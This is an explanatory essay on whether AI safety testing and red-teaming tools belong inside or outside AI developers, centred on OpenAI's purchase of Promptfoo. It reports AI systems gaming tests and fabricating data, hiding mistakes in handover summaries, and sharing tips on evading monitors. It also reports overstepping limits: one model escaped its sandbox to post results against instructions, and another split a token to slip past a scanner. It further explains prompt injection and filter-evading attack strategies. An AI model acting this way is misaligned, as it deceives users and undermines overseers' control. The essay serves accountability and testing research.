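# Should AI safety testing and security tools sit inside or outside AI developers?

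## What counts as safety tooling, and what do inside and outside mean?

AI safety testing means examining an AI system to learn what it can do, how it behaves and whether its protections hold. Developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train and release AI models, do much of this work. Consultancies, nonprofit laboratories, government institutes and individual researchers do the rest. Safety tooling is the software they all use to put thousands of questions to a model, simulate attacks on it, score its answers, or monitor its behavior once people are using it.

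The question of who should do the testing and own the tools became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI bought Promptfoo, a maker of security-testing software, and OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to let outside evaluators work within their companies. A developer's own staff see a model first and can change it, but they also work for the company that wants to sell it. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complaining that “companies write their own tests and they grade themselves”.

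### The work in dispute

Security testers look for ways an attacker could turn a system against its owner or users. Some attacks make a model output personal information from its training data. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text the system reads, such as an email, and the system follows them. Red-teaming is the general name for trying to make a system fail in order to find its faults.

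An evaluation is a structured test, and a capability evaluation measures the most a model can do, including things its developer doesn't want it to be able to do, such as breaking into a computer network. Testers often want a version of the model that answers any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes lending such a version to outside biology experts. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the highest budget, so even the best score is only a lower bound on what the model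 can do.

Tests of behaviour check whether a model tends to lie, go beyond its task or deliberately score badly, which testers call sandbagging, when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies deception by AI models, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that Apollo found signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples. When a model suspects a test, its good conduct is weaker evidence of how it tends to behave.

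Safeguards are the refusals, filters and other measures that limit harmful use. Safeguard testers need them switched on, as they are for customers, while capability testers usually want them off. UK AISI found one attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking material across the malicious requests OpenAI supplied.

After testing ends, monitoring continues: software or people watch a system in use and flag what looks wrong. The system may be in internal deployment, meaning that only the developer's employees use it. Monitoring can catch faults that nobody thought to test for, but only once they have begun to happen. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that some evaluators examine a company's safety procedures instead of its models.

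### Testing a model and testing a product

Many businesses rent a model from a developer instead of training one. They write instructions for it, connect it to their own databases and offer it to customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading developers, excludes these businesses because a developer controls the basic behaviour that all the later products depend on.

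The two jobs differ in what the tester can see. A developer can test a model against a huge range of uses, but it does not know that a particular shop has let the model issue refunds. The shop knows what it has permitted but cannot see how the model was trained. A model that passes its developer's tests can still become dangerous if it is carelessly connected to other systems, and a carefully built product can inherit a weakness from its model, so both the model and the product need testing.

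### Safety work as a first-class concern

A developer treats testing as a first-class concern when it plans the tests together with the training run, gives them their own staff and computing power, and is willing to delay the release over a bad result. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the resulting routine to NPR as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the developer decides whether to release.

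Outside testers rarely get that much time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that testers often have 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even a thorough test of the final checkpoint, the last version of a model saved during training, comes too late. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trouble arose much earlier in development than any final test.

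Starting safety testing early achieves little if testers can't delay a launch. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Outside evaluators can face a version of the same problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations “may not amount to much” if developers give the findings little weight.

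### Tool, operator, verdict, decision

When a company announces that it has tested a model, it groups together the tool, the person who ran it, the verdict on the results and the decision about what to do. OpenAI separates two of these, using "evaluation" for a particular test and "assessment" for the broader judgement of whether the evidence supports a claim.

A testing tool may already contain part of the verdict. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes that a language model often does the scoring in automated tests. The grader, the program or model that marks each answer as a pass or a failure, can make mistakes. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, first put GPT-5.4 at roughly 13 hours of human work. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned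 some of its passes through shortcuts in the tests. Without those passes, the estimate from the same runs fell to about 6 hours.

The decision is a further step. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow the international standards in separating the analysis of how likely and how severe a harm is from the choice of whether to accept it. (The standards, confusingly, call that choice "risk evaluation".)

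Each of the four can be inside or outside independently of the others. UK AISI, a government body, built part of its attack on GPT-5.5 with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. It reached its own verdict, but OpenAI still made the decision about release. With gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download, OpenAI's staff ran the experiments because few outsiders have the necessary infrastructure. Outside reviewers judged the methods, and OpenAI chose which recommendations to adopt and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

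### Seven arrangements

A tester is independent if the developer does not control its ownership, pay, methods, conclusions or publication. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets minimum standards for outside evaluators who work within a developer. No developer should own or govern them or do other significant business with them, no payment should depend on their findings, and they should keep full editorial control.

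The terms for outside assessors vary. OpenAI offers to pay all of its assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. Excerpts from its contracts show that testers need written approval before publishing and must treat anything they discover by using an unreleased model as confidential. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, publishes its own reports. It lets developers point out confidential business information but does not let them remove unfavourable results. Assessors can also have non-financial incentives. METR has disclosed that free use of AI products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

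Embedded evaluators, third parties whose staff work inside a developer, have their own contracts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists checkpoints, source code and training data among the things they may see at OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's right to publish, subject to redactions of confidential material.

| Arrangement | Ownership | Pay | Access | Control of publication |
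|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Inside | Inside: salaries | Widest: training records, checkpoints, colleagues | Inside: the developer writes the system card, its public report on the model |
| Tool owned by a developer | Inside, whoever runs the tool | Inside for the toolmakers; varies for users | Whatever the person running it has | Depends on who runs it and on the licence |
| Paid contractor | Outside | Inside: a fee from the developer | Middling: early models, sometimes without safeguards | Mixed: OpenAI reviews and approves the text |
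| Invited nonprofit | Outside | Mixed: SecureBio takes its costs for some jobs and nothing for others | Middling: early models, often for a few days | Mostly outside, with redaction of confidential details |
| Embedded evaluator | Outside | Varies by contract | Deep: internal models, code and some staff | Mixed: the evaluator writes, the developer may request redactions |
| Government institute | Outside: the state | Outside: public money | Middling to deep, by agreement with the developer | Mostly outside, within the terms of access |
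| Uninvited researcher | Outside | Outside, unless the developer pays a reward | Shallow: the public product | Outside, at the researcher's own legal risk |

Only the first and last rows are inside or outside the developer in every column. The in-house team sees everything but has the least credibility. The uninvited researcher is independent of the developer but sees only what any customer sees. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party evaluators have only that much access too. The rows in between are attempts to gain access without giving up too much independence.

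### Two purposes

People test AI systems to find and fix faults, and to give others, such as customers, insurers, regulators and the public, reason to believe that the systems have few faults. Brundage and colleagues similarly distinguish audits that inform a private decision from audits that make a promise credible where trust is scarce. They argue that a single kind of audit cannot do both equally well.

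Fixing a model's failures and giving outsiders results they can trust require different things from testing. An engineer who wants to fix a failure needs the exact input that caused it, preferably the same day and from someone who will speak freely. A sceptical reader needs a tester whom the engineer could not influence. SecureBio gives developers summary statistics but withholds the answers to its private tests, so that nobody can tune a model to pass particular questions. It also keeps another set of tasks that it shares with no one. These precautions protect the meaning of the score but deny engineers the detail that would help them most.

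Companies have long hired penetration testers to break into their computer systems and then help fix the weaknesses they find. Brundage and colleagues take this as evidence that testers can attack a system while cooperating with its owner. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes dividing the work so that internal teams assess a model's capabilities and safeguards, while third parties confirm the results and add expertise. However, third parties who only check the developer's claims will miss whatever the developer never thought to examine.

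### One fault, from discovery to assurance

Suppose a retailer builds a customer-service agent on a developer's model. The agent reads emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. A fraudster emails a complaint about a late parcel and adds, in white text on a white background, an instruction to find another customer's order and reply with the delivery address. The agent follows this hidden instruction, which is called a prompt injection.

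The retailer's own testers are best placed to find the fault before launch. They know which databases the agent can reach, and they can send it thousands of hostile emails in a copy of the system without harming real customers. The developer's staff could find the underlying weakness sooner, in an early checkpoint, but they know nothing about this retailer's order system. After launch, an uninvited researcher might come across the fault and need somewhere to report it. OpenAI's bug bounty, a standing offer of rewards for such reports, covers prompt injections against its own agents if they work at least 50% of the time. A threshold like that filters out noise, but it is a poor measure of danger. If an attack works on 20% of emails, and each attempt is independent, a fraudster who sends ten emails has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

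The repair is up to the two companies. The retailer can restrict the agent to orders from the sender's verified account, which stops this leak even if the model still obeys hidden text. The developer can train the model to treat an email's contents as information, not commands. That takes longer and is unlikely to work every time, but it helps every other business that uses the model. An outsider can supply the exact email and, later, new attacks.

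A fresh set of attacks matters because a repair team tends to test against the attack it already knows. Even if a hundred new attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers also adapt, unlike a random sample. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise acknowledges that when in-house tests of a model's behaviour find no failures, this does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

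Public assurance calls for a different tester, because the retailer and the developer both gain from announcing that the fault is fixed. Their customers have more reason to believe a tester that neither company owns, and that chose the attacks, saw the agent as the retailer runs it, and could have published a bad result. That tester would need to know about the model as well as the retailer's business. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a business that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

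They also warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. If the developer updates the model next month, the old email may work again. The retailer holds the live messages and logs, so it has to watch for this and decide whether to switch the agent off.

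## What changed when OpenAI bought Promptfoo?

Promptfoo makes software that attacks AI applications and grades their responses. Ian Webster started it as an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and reuse, while leading the language-model engineering team at Discord, a chat service. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, he built it on nights and weekends because existing security scanners could not check for problems such as prompt injection. He and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it in 2024, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying the company.

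By then the tool had a large following for a firm of 23 people. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, counted more than 350,000 developers who had used it, 130,000 who used it each month, and teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500, or more than 125 companies. The Next Web gives a figure of a little over 30 for July 2025, but it covers only companies running the paid platform. Many of the others presumably use the free version. OpenAI did not disclose the price. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* puts Promptfoo's total funding at more than $23 million and its reported valuation, after a funding round in July 2025, at $86 million.

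OpenAI wanted the tool for Frontier, a platform it had launched a month earlier, where companies build and run what it calls AI coworkers. Early customers included Uber and the insurer State Farm. These agents work inside a company's databases, customer records and ticketing systems, so a successful attack on one can do more damage than an attack on a chatbot. OpenAI planned to build automated attacks into the platform, help engineers find and fix faults while developing an agent, and keep records of the tests for compliance.

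In its announcement, OpenAI said it would keep building the open-source project. Only the founders, in their own announcement, promised that Promptfoo would keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". That promise matters most to a company whose agent runs on Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Neither promise had an end date.

### How a test runs

*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), by the security company NVISO, describes three parts of an automated red-teaming test. The target is the system under test, an attacking model writes hostile messages to it, and a grader judges the replies.

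The retailer whose customer-service agent leaked an address to a fraudster could use Promptfoo to test a repaired version. Its engineers would write a configuration file with the agent's web address, a description of its purpose and a list of attacks to try. The description should state that customers may see and get refunds for only their own orders. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* explains that the software uses the description to write relevant attacks and judge the agent's replies.

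The attacks come from plugins, modules that each produce one kind of hostile message. They cover hidden instructions, leaks of personal data, unauthorised contracts and many other problems. The engineers can also write their own rules in plain English. One of Promptfoo's example rules forbids an agent to disclose another customer's order, the same problem the retailer has.

Each plugin generates only five attacks by default. If an attack works 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, all five will fail in about a third of scans, and the engineers will see a clean result despite a serious fault.

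Promptfoo makes up for some of this with strategies, which change how an attack reaches the target. A strategy might encode the message so that a filter doesn't recognise it, or spread the request over a conversation that starts innocently and escalates. For some strategies, Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a loop in which the software sends an attack, checks the reply and, if the attack failed, uses the results of earlier attempts to write another. It stops when an attack succeeds or it reaches a set limit. This is closer to how a real attacker behaves than a fixed list of questions.

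The software sends the attacks from the user's own machine. Promptfoo's *Getting started* notes that the software can therefore attack anything the machine can reach, including internal applications the public never sees. The retailer can use it to test the whole agent, with a copy of the order database attached.

The grader then marks each reply as a pass or a fail, with a score between 0 and 1. It often errs because it has too little information about the application. If the retailer's description omits whose orders a customer may see, the grader can't distinguish a leak from a legitimate answer. Users can correct the grader by giving it instructions that override the standard criteria, showing it examples of acceptable answers, or changing a verdict by hand. A bank needs this kind of control if it wants its agent to discuss a fund's fees but never to recommend the fund. But because users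 have this control, a clean Promptfoo report proves little to an outsider who doesn't know who configured the scan, as was already the case before OpenAI bought the company.

The final report lists each weakness with its type, severity, suggested repairs and the attack that exposed it. After fixing the agent, the engineers can run the scan again and include the attacks that got through last time.

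### Is the default grader an OpenAI model?

Some commentators on the deal have claimed that an OpenAI model grades Promptfoo's tests by default, which is true of its security scans. Promptfoo's *About the Grader* lists GPT-5 as the default grader, and a standard scan uses the customer's OpenAI account for grading. If the customer has no OpenAI account, the grading requests go through Promptfoo's servers.

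For ordinary quality tests, such as checking whether an agent answers politely, the grader instead depends on which accounts the customer has, according to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*. A customer with only an Anthropic account gets a Claude model, and one with only a Google account gets Gemini.

The preference for OpenAI's models almost certainly predates the purchase. An earlier version of Promptfoo's documentation named GPT-4 as the default grader, and GPT-4 was long out of date by March 2026. It is also not unusual for such a tool to rely on one developer's models. Another testing kit, described in Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart*, uses a Claude model as both attacker and judge by default.

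Customers can replace Promptfoo's grader with a few lines of configuration, and the substitute can be a model running on their own computer. Replacing the attacker is harder, partly because Promptfoo's documentation is inconsistent about where the attacks come from. *Red team Configuration* says in one passage that the customer's OpenAI account generates them by default, and in another that a remote service run by Promptfoo does. *Architecture* also says the remote service generates them. The documentation is also unclear about whether the setting that changes the grader changes the attacker too. The configuration guide says it does, but elsewhere Promptfoo says the setting controls only how the software grades results. A customer can switch the remote service off, though Promptfoo warns that most models then write poor attacks. Part of the reliance on OpenAI comes from its competitors' rules.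 Promptfoo warns that some companies, including Anthropic, may disable the accounts of customers who use their models to generate harmful tests, and it recommends staying with OpenAI.

### How ownership could bias the results

TinyFish, an AI company, argued both for and against the deal in its newsletter. It said most teams skip red-teaming because it sits outside the software they use every day, so building it into Frontier would lead to more testing. But it also pointed to two precedents from finance. More than half of what Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was for non-audit work, and before 2008 credit-rating agencies took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. TinyFish argued that commercial incentives gradually changed what got scrutinised in both cases, without anyone needing to act in bad faith.

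The comparison fits some uses of Promptfoo better than others. A retailer that scans its own agent will bear the losses if the scan misses a fault, so it has every reason to want harsh results. Investors who relied on Enron's audited accounts had no such control over the auditor. The closer parallel is a company that buys agents on Frontier and then relies on a Frontier test report, since OpenAI profits from the sale of the agents and also owns the test. (TinyFish further claims that a company whose models Promptfoo tested was also an investor in Promptfoo. It doesn't name the company, and none of the investors The Next Web lists is a model developer.)

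OpenAI could influence the results without changing any scores. It could be slow to add attacks that its own models handle badly, or give them a low default severity so they appear at the bottom of the report. There is no sign of this in the catalogue. In late November 2026 it included tests of whether a coding agent weakens the checks on its own work, or plants changes that leak data after the job is done. OpenAI sells a coding agent, Codex, so these tests could embarrass it as much as anyone. Still, an outsider can't tell from the catalogue which attacks the engineers decided not to add.

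The grader could accidentally favour OpenAI's models. If GPT-5 is running a retailer's agent and doesn't detect that a reply gives away private information, it may also miss the problem when it grades that reply, and the test would record a pass. A different model would be more likely to catch the mistake, though it would miss others.

OpenAI also pays the engineers and decides what they work on. It could prioritize Frontier and add support for new Claude and Gemini models late, or neglect the free version. Users would easily notice this but would struggle to prevent it.

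The last concern is what OpenAI might learn about its competitors. A standard scan of an agent built on Claude sends the agent's replies, including its failures, to GPT-5. These would show OpenAI where Claude is weak in realistic applications, which is commercially valuable. Customers have to rely on OpenAI's data policies because they can't see what happens on its servers.

Promptfoo's users can try to protect themselves by inspecting the code, changing the grader, or moving to a copy of the software that someone else maintains. The table shows how much each would help.

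| Source of bias | Open code | A different grader | A copy maintained by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attacks the tool covers | Partly. Anyone can see gaps in the catalogue, but not how the remote service writes attacks | No | Yes, if the maintainers keep adding attacks |
| The default grader | Partly. Users can see the default and the grading instructions, but not the model's blind spots | Yes, as far as favouring OpenAI is concerned | Only if the copy also uses a different grader |
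| Priorities for new features | No. It reveals neglect but doesn't supply engineers | No | Yes, for as long as someone pays for the work |
| Knowledge of competitors' weaknesses | No | Partly. OpenAI no longer grades the replies, but the remote service may still receive details of the scan | Yes, if the copy uses neither OpenAI's models nor its servers |

Maintaining a separate copy of Promptfoo helps with the most problems but takes the most work. Promptfoo's code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. OpenAI could put future versions under a stricter licence, but people could keep using and developing the versions already released. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, counts 394 contributors to the project and 2,663 copies on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. People make such copies for many reasons, and none of these copies appears to have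 become an established alternative. Anyone who tried to build one would have to replace the remote attack service and keep up with every new model.

### What has happened since the announcement

The purchase appears to have closed within about a week of its announcement in March, when OpenAI said closing was still subject to the usual conditions. Promptfoo said in a notice dated 16 March that it "has joined OpenAI", and by mid-April it was calling itself part of OpenAI on the project's home page. Neither company seems to have published a formal notice of completion.

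OpenAI has kept the promise about open source so far. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which takes its figures from GitHub, lists the project under the MIT licence on 9 November, with a release on 25 October and new code that same day. The free edition is limited to 10,000 probes, or test messages, a month. Neither announcement included a commitment on such limits, so OpenAI could lower the number without breaking a promise.

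It has also kept the founders' promise about competitors. Releases since the purchase have added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and people with a Claude subscription can use it for grading without buying separate access. When a grader needs to open files and inspect an agent's work, Promptfoo accepts Anthropic's coding agent as well as OpenAI's. The choice of default graders shows no obvious favouritism either. In November 2026, the default for Anthropic customers, Claude Sonnet 5, was newer than GPT-5.

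Promptfoo shows signs of neglect, but they affect OpenAI's models as well. In late November 2026, its guide to configuring a scan still recommended GPT-4.1 as a "state-of-the-art" model for writing attacks, more than a year after GPT-5 replaced it.

OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a managed testing service for large companies, called OpenAI Red Teaming, alongside the free tool. It doesn't mention Frontier, so it is unclear whether this service is the promised Frontier integration. TinyFish wrote in March that OpenAI had called Frontier an open platform that could manage other companies' agents, but had not explained how Promptfoo's tests would apply to those agents.

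Customers of the managed service may test only what they own or have permission to test, and they need OpenAI's written permission to use the service to look for weaknesses in anyone else's code. This rule probably exists to prevent hacking, but it also gives OpenAI a say over which outsiders may use the service to examine a third party's product. The open-source tool's licence has no such condition. If OpenAI let the free version decline, independent researchers would lose an important tool that they can use without OpenAI's permission.

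Neither the press coverage of the deal nor the project's documentation contains evidence that OpenAI has biased Promptfoo's attacks or scores in its own favour. This is only mildly reassuring, because a customer who scans one agent with one grader could not notice a bias. To find one, someone would have to run the same attacks against models from several developers, have different graders and human reviewers mark the same replies, and check whether GPT-5 was unusually lenient towards OpenAI's models.

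### Other buyers of testing companies

Several other testing companies have found buyers that don't train frontier models. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, agreed in early November 2026 to buy Dreadnode, whose platform runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents, and Fiddler, which traces what deployed agents do. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026) gives reported prices of $95 million for Dreadnode and $400 million for Fiddler. Neither purchase had closed when Otto wrote the article.

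CrowdStrike has no model of its own to make look good, so it avoids OpenAI's main conflict of interest. But it sells protection against misbehaving agents, including what it calls an AI Kill Switch, so frightening test results could help its sales. A customer might reasonably prefer an owner that gains from finding too many faults to one that gains from finding too few. Still, constant false alarms also do harm, because engineers stop reading the reports.

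An acquisition can also leave frontier developers with fewer external testers when the buyer isn't an AI developer. Haize Labs had worked on red-teaming and safeguards with frontier developers before Beacon, a Toronto company that owns 45 software businesses, bought it in September 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* that the team became Beacon's applied research group. It now works mainly on software for customers such as campgrounds and construction companies. Unless Beacon lets the team keep outside clients, frontier developers have one fewer external tester.

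SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) covers a purchase that looks more like OpenAI's. Anaconda, which distributes programming tools, bought Enkrypt AI to add security and compliance features to its platform for building AI applications. Like OpenAI, it will sell customers both a platform for building agents and the tools to test them. However, Anaconda doesn't compete with model developers.

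These sales have left fewer independent companies. Of the six commercial red-teaming platforms that Agent Security Index compares, three have been sold or have agreed to a sale: Enkrypt AI, Dreadnode and SPLX, which the security company Zscaler bought. The index lists no outside owner for the other three, Mindgard, Adversa AI and Gray Swan.

A testing company can also decline to sell. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, reportedly refused an offer from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, lists Goodfire as one of four embedded assessors, so OpenAI can get Goodfire's help without owning the company.

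### Do competitors keep dealing with a supplier that has taken a side?

If OpenAI's competitors stopped using or cooperating with Promptfoo, the tool would get worse at testing their models even if OpenAI did nothing wrong. Two other deals show how quickly this can happen.

Scale AI supplies training data, the examples and human judgements that models learn from, and it used to work for several competing developers. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within days Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but said it had started winding down before the deal, so Meta's stake may not explain every departure. Customers had good reason to worry, because the data a developer orders can reveal what it is trying to teach its next model.

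Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, offered its users models from several developers. SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, bought Cursor in 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor's customers faced losing OpenAI's models because of a dispute between two other companies.

Promptfoo is less exposed on both counts. Scale's customers had to reveal their plans in order to use its services, whereas a developer can use Promptfoo without telling OpenAI anything if it runs the code on its own machines, uses its own grader and switches off the remote service. Cursor needed OpenAI's cooperation to offer OpenAI's models, but Promptfoo's users generally connect to models through their own accounts, so Anthropic or Google could not cut them all off by closing one account. Either company could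 still make testing difficult by closing the accounts of customers who generate attacks.

In April 2026, a month after joining OpenAI, Promptfoo still described its tool as "Used by OpenAI and Anthropic". The line may have been left over from before the sale, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic uses the tool for anything sensitive. A managed service is more likely to lose its owner's competitors as customers, as Scale did. To test an unreleased model through OpenAI Red Teaming, a competitor would have to show OpenAI the model's failures before anyone else saw them.

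Companies that no longer trust Promptfoo can choose another free tool, but most of the well-known ones also belong to companies with a stake in AI. NVIDIA owns garak, Microsoft owns PyRIT and Tencent owns A.I.G. Inspect is an exception because it comes from UK AISI, which has no model to sell.

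## Does testing inside the developer find faults earlier and get more of them fixed?

OpenAI bought Promptfoo partly so that companies building agents could find faults during development instead of after launch. Developers make a similar case for testing their own models. Their staff can examine early checkpoints and the data a model learns from, and they can test throughout training, while an outside tester may get two weeks at the end. Staff also know how the system works and how people use it, and they can change the model when they find a fault.

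Every step of the argument has to hold. Access to a checkpoint is useless if nobody examines it, and a fault that staff find in March but don't fix will still be there in a June release. The argument also assumes that fixing faults early is better than fixing them later, which software engineers have believed for decades on surprisingly little evidence.

### Do late repairs cost a hundred times more?

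According to a popular rule, a fault that costs $1 to fix at the start of a software project costs $100 to fix at the end. The reasoning is plausible, since one wrong sentence in a specification can lead programmers to write hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with tests and manuals to match.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of the rule to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and its related works. Boehm based his curve on large projects of the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. Nobody published the underlying data points, and for two of the four companies it is unclear whether "cost" meant hours or money. Boehm himself found a flatter curve for small projects. Later authors often made the evidence look stronger than it was. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sources as studies of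 the cost of errors, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and four of the nine were fictitious examples. Still, the professionals in a small survey by Menzies and colleagues agreed with a version of the rule more strongly than with ten other well-known claims about software.

To test the rule, the researchers used records from 171 projects that ran between 2006 and 2014, including banking systems and medical devices. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and noted the stages at which each fault entered the project and was removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of faults it removed. They then compared faults that entered at the same stage but remained for different lengths of time.

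A coding mistake took a median of 10 minutes to resolve in code review and 13 minutes in system testing. Mistakes in the requirements took 13 minutes at the first review and 33 minutes in integration testing, but the times varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for planning errors, which took 8 minutes in the earliest review and 24 minutes in unit testing. Boehm's curve for large projects rises a hundredfold before delivery, and an increase that large should have been easy to see.

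The study does not cover faults that customers find after delivery, which may well cost more to fix. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported that late repairs on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones, but they did not release their data. The projects in the study also had little in common with a large AI training run. Most were small, with a median team of six, and all used a careful method of planning and inspection developed by the institute that employed two of the study's four authors.

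Developers therefore can't rely on the hundredfold figure to justify testing early. A simpler reason to test early is that a fault in a released model can leak data or damage someone's systems before anyone repairs it, even if the repair is cheap. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't repair their copies at all.

### Faults that appear only in training records

An AI agent on a long task produces more text than it can take in at once, so it periodically writes a summary for a fresh instance of the model to continue from. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some of these summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes from the user.

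IT之家's *OpenAI披露GPT-5.6 Sol异常行为* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes two examples. One agent, building a financial model, could not find the historical data the user wanted. In its summary, it proposed filling a worksheet with plausible figures for 2024 and disclosing this only if asked. Another agent, compiling a supplier catalogue without internet access, noted in its summary that some sources might not match their labels, and told the next instance to leave this out of the final answer unless necessary. The next instance did not follow the instruction in either case.

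OpenAI caught the behaviour by monitoring the training run, which an outsider would have struggled to do. METR (2026) tested Sol before its release and listed what OpenAI provided: the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. The list includes no training records.

Yet OpenAI's staff did not catch it especially early. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery to 9 July 2026, the same date as OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. Staff had access to every summary but noticed the problem only when the model was ready for release.

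OpenAI may have fixed the problem in time for its next model. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, in *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, reports that OpenAI detected such notes in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training Sol and 0.27% while training GPT-6 Astra. This eightfold drop is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it has fixed the specific problem. But other differences between the two models might also explain the drop, and nobody outside OpenAI can check these counts.

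Other faults in Sol were visible from outside OpenAI. METR found that Sol cheated on tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI's own monitoring had also caught the cheating, and The Decoder reports that METR praised the company for sharing this openly.

### How quickly do insiders notice?

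A developer that tests continuously should find faults soon after they appear. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, describes six incidents of misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend. For some of them, press coverage gives the dates when the fault appeared and when it was found.

On 15 May 2026, an internal model looking for earnings figures used an access key that someone had left exposed on GitHub. When it could not retrieve the figures even with the key, it made them up. OpenAI discovered this ten days later. On 18 July, an unreleased model related to Astra wrote instructions unrelated to its task into its summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI discovered this after 22 days.

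Another model had found the answer to a question but needed a source to cite, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it. Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates this to October 2025. It appears to be an incident OpenAI discovered on 25 May 2026, about seven months later. A delay of ten days or three weeks may leave time to correct a model before its release, but in seven months a developer can train and release another one.

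Outsiders can sometimes spot misbehaviour without any access to the developer. Fortune (2026) reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 publicly visible edits by AI agents on a largely dormant German programming wiki. According to the researchers, OpenAI's agents had spent roughly two months there sharing tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors.

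### What employees learn by using a model

In 2026, OpenAI began limited internal deployment of a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, and the model followed those. Its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, blocked the upload. Earlier models had stopped at this point, but this one spent about an hour searching, found a weakness in the sandbox and posted the result. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other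 contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password, in its code. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the code ran, so the scanner did not detect the token. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI's tests and controls focused on shorter tasks and single actions, so they were poorly suited to catching this kind of persistence.

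Internal use also shows how often a model misbehaves in ordinary work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples include uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service and inventing research results. An outsider who tried 200 similar tasks would have about a 60% chance of seeing no such action, while a company that gives the model thousands of tasks a day would see several daily.

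### Can insiders fix what they find?

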